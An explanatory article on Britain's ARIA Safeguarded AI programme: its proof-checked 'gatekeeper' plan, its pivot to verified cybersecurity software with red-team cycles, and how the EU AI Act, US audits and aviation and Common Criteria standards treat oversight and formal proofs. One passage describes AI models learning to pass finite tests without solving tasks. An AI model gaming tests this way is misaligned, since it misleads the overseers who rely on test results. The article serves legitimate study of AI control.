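Dalrymple hoped that success would also change how governments and companies behave. He used a simple game-theory model in which each player decides whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the worst risks have passed. In the model, players currently believe that this path needs 30 years of research and would meanwhile earn 3% of what unrestricted AI could, so none of them wants to cooperate.

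He thought a successful programme could change the players' beliefs to 13 years and 6%. Cooperation would then be a rational choice for each player that expected the others to cooperate. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The conclusion depends on the numbers, which were modelling assumptions, and on players trusting each other to keep to the agreement.

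ARIA began funding possible users of the gatekeeper before it existed. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine research teams joined the applications area, two of them led by Oxford researchers. For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant. The conditions included non-profit status and strong governance and security. Applications closed on 1 October 2025.

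### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA never awarded the £18 million grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explains that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He concluded that general-purpose models would soon have most of the skills the grant was meant to develop, and that the selection would probably end without a winner. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping immediately, and Dalrymple and the agency's chief executive quickly agreed.

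The £18 million went to the tools instead. Their scope grew from controlling physical machines to software, computer chips and groups of AI agents that people can audit. One planned tool is a database that accepts a new statement only if it comes with a valid proof. Many agents could then add to the same large model, such as one of a power grid, without having to trust each other's work. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use.

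Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the tools in training. A model rewarded for passing a finite set of tests can learn to pass them without solving the task. A proof checker that requires correctness for every input is harder to cheat this way.

The applications area changed for a different reason. ARIA says it had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now regards as false. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, criminals can avoid a gate, because it restrains only the people who choose to install one.

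ARIA therefore dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids, though teams from the first round could finish their work. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. In May 2026 she published the second thesis, which describes timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow as less likely than before. The programme's main aim became resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents.

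The original plan would have produced a gate in front of the firm's own payment agent. Under the new plan, the firm's bank would get software that somebody else's agent cannot break into. Proof checkers remain essential, because AI will write much of that software and nobody can read it all. But the proofs now mainly protect the systems a hostile AI might attack, whereas in the first thesis they were meant to restrict the AI itself.

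ARIA stopped before anyone had trained the controller that was meant to outperform uncertified ones, so the programme never ran the planned test of the sceptics' second claim. The change is therefore not evidence that gatekeepers don't work, though it is some evidence against a political strategy that needs the leading developers to hold back while researchers build the gate.

### Proofs for cybersecurity

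ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals explains why cybersecurity comes first. Someone attacking a computer over a network can only send it data. If the software is proven to do only what its designers intended, whatever data it receives, the attacker has no vulnerability to exploit.

The argument applies to only some cyberattacks, because the call excludes those that deceive employees, exploit wrong settings, corrupt a supplier's products or measure physical signals from a machine. It would exclude the fraudster who persuaded a clerk to change a supplier's bank details. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

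The need has since become more visible. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The call offered £20 million to teams that would build security software and prove its most important properties, as HACMS had done for aircraft. Each team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and proves for six weeks, and in the seventh an independent red team that could watch the whole process tries to break the result. In the eighth week, the builders study the attacks and choose a new, usually more ambitious target. ARIA included the red team because even a valid proof can rest on an incomplete specification or a false assumption, as it acknowledges in the call.

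ARIA has since chosen eight projects worth £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The containment work is closest to the gatekeeper in the first thesis. Under the call, the first projects were due to start in September 2026 and all were due to finish by the end of November 2027. By late November 2026, ARIA's programme page described the projects' aims but gave no results from the red team. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further application deadline of 31 October 2026, and the agency continues to accept proposals.

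Results from the earlier application teams are also preliminary. ARIA highlights a team led by HASH, a start-up, that works on the supply of medicines. The team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified promising uses for AI with guarantees. It is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's account includes no figures for costs or delivery times and no example of a gate that controls real deliveries, so the sceptics' claim that nobody would use such a system also remains open.

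Britain is spending more on testing. In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release. That increase is about twice the entire budget of the Safeguarded AI programme.

### What AI laws and agreements ask for

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or assess whether a person can repay a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. When a system identifies a person, for example from camera footage of a public square, two qualified people must normally confirm the match separately before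 anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending. For AI inside products that European safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

A lender that installs a verified gate must still comply with Article 14, however good the proof, because the article requires that a person be able to intervene. That person can still work alongside the gate. Suppose the gate blocks any loan whose repayments would exceed a third of the applicant's income. If the overseer refuses some of the loans that the gate has approved, every loan issued still obeys the rule. The guarantee does not cover blocked loans that she releases, so the lender could let her decide those cases outside the AI system and record them as exceptions.

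The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce the serious risks they find. Neither these provisions nor Article 14 mentions formal proof. A developer may use a formal proof to support its case, but it must still carry out the tests.

American measures focus more on auditors. Illinois has turned to independent audits of AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

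An audit could cover much of what a proof doesn't. If the firm had its payment agent audited, the auditor could find out who approved the list of payees, whether the table of bank fees is current and whether anyone has kept a second password to the account. She could also recheck a year's certificates with her own software. But a duty to undergo audits doesn't by itself oblige a company to have a gate.

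### Standards that accept formal proofs

Aircraft software has some of the most detailed rules on when a proof may count as evidence. Its developers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators recognise. It sorts software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (loss of the aircraft) to level E (no effect on safety). DO-333, a 2011 supplement, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs.

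The conditions in DO-333 resemble those for a verified gate. The developer must show that the method is sound and justify every assumption. For example, a proof that a program never divides by zero may assume that a sensor's reading is always positive, and the developer must then explain why it always will be. Some testing on the type of computer used in the aircraft is still compulsory, because the proof covers only the code. Before DO-333, Airbus had already replaced tests of small pieces of code with proofs for some of the A380's software.

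DO-333 is optional, and developers can still certify level A software by reviews and tests alone. This weakens the comparison with aviation that Dalrymple and colleagues make. Regulators expect an aircraft system to have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing catastrophically per flight hour. But DO-178C prescribes how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test the software, without assigning it a failure rate. A rule requiring a quantitative guarantee from AI developers would therefore demand something aviation regulators do not demand for conventional software.

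Neural networks fit badly into DO-178C because it calls for developers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement, which nobody can do for a network's individual weights. Another aviation standard, ASTM F3269, offers a way around this with the same basic design as the simplex architecture. Developers concentrate their assurance work on the monitor and the backup instead of the complex function. This is probably the closest existing standard to a gate for AI outputs, although it doesn't require a formal proof.

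The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, requires formal proof at EAL7, the highest of its seven assurance levels. The developer must formally describe the product's security policy, functions and design, and prove that these descriptions agree. The standard does not require a proof that the code matches the design, though seL4's developers provided one for their kernel. Few products have reached EAL7. Some of them are data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, a property that is as easy to state precisely as a spending limit.

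A product needs EAL7 only if a buyer or a government requires it. EAL7 certificates also lose much of their value abroad. Some 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but generally only up to EAL2, because higher levels depend more on the evaluating laboratory's judgement. If the developer shared a machine-checked proof, a foreign agency could run the check itself, but it would still need someone it trusts to confirm that the delivered device matches the one the proof describes.
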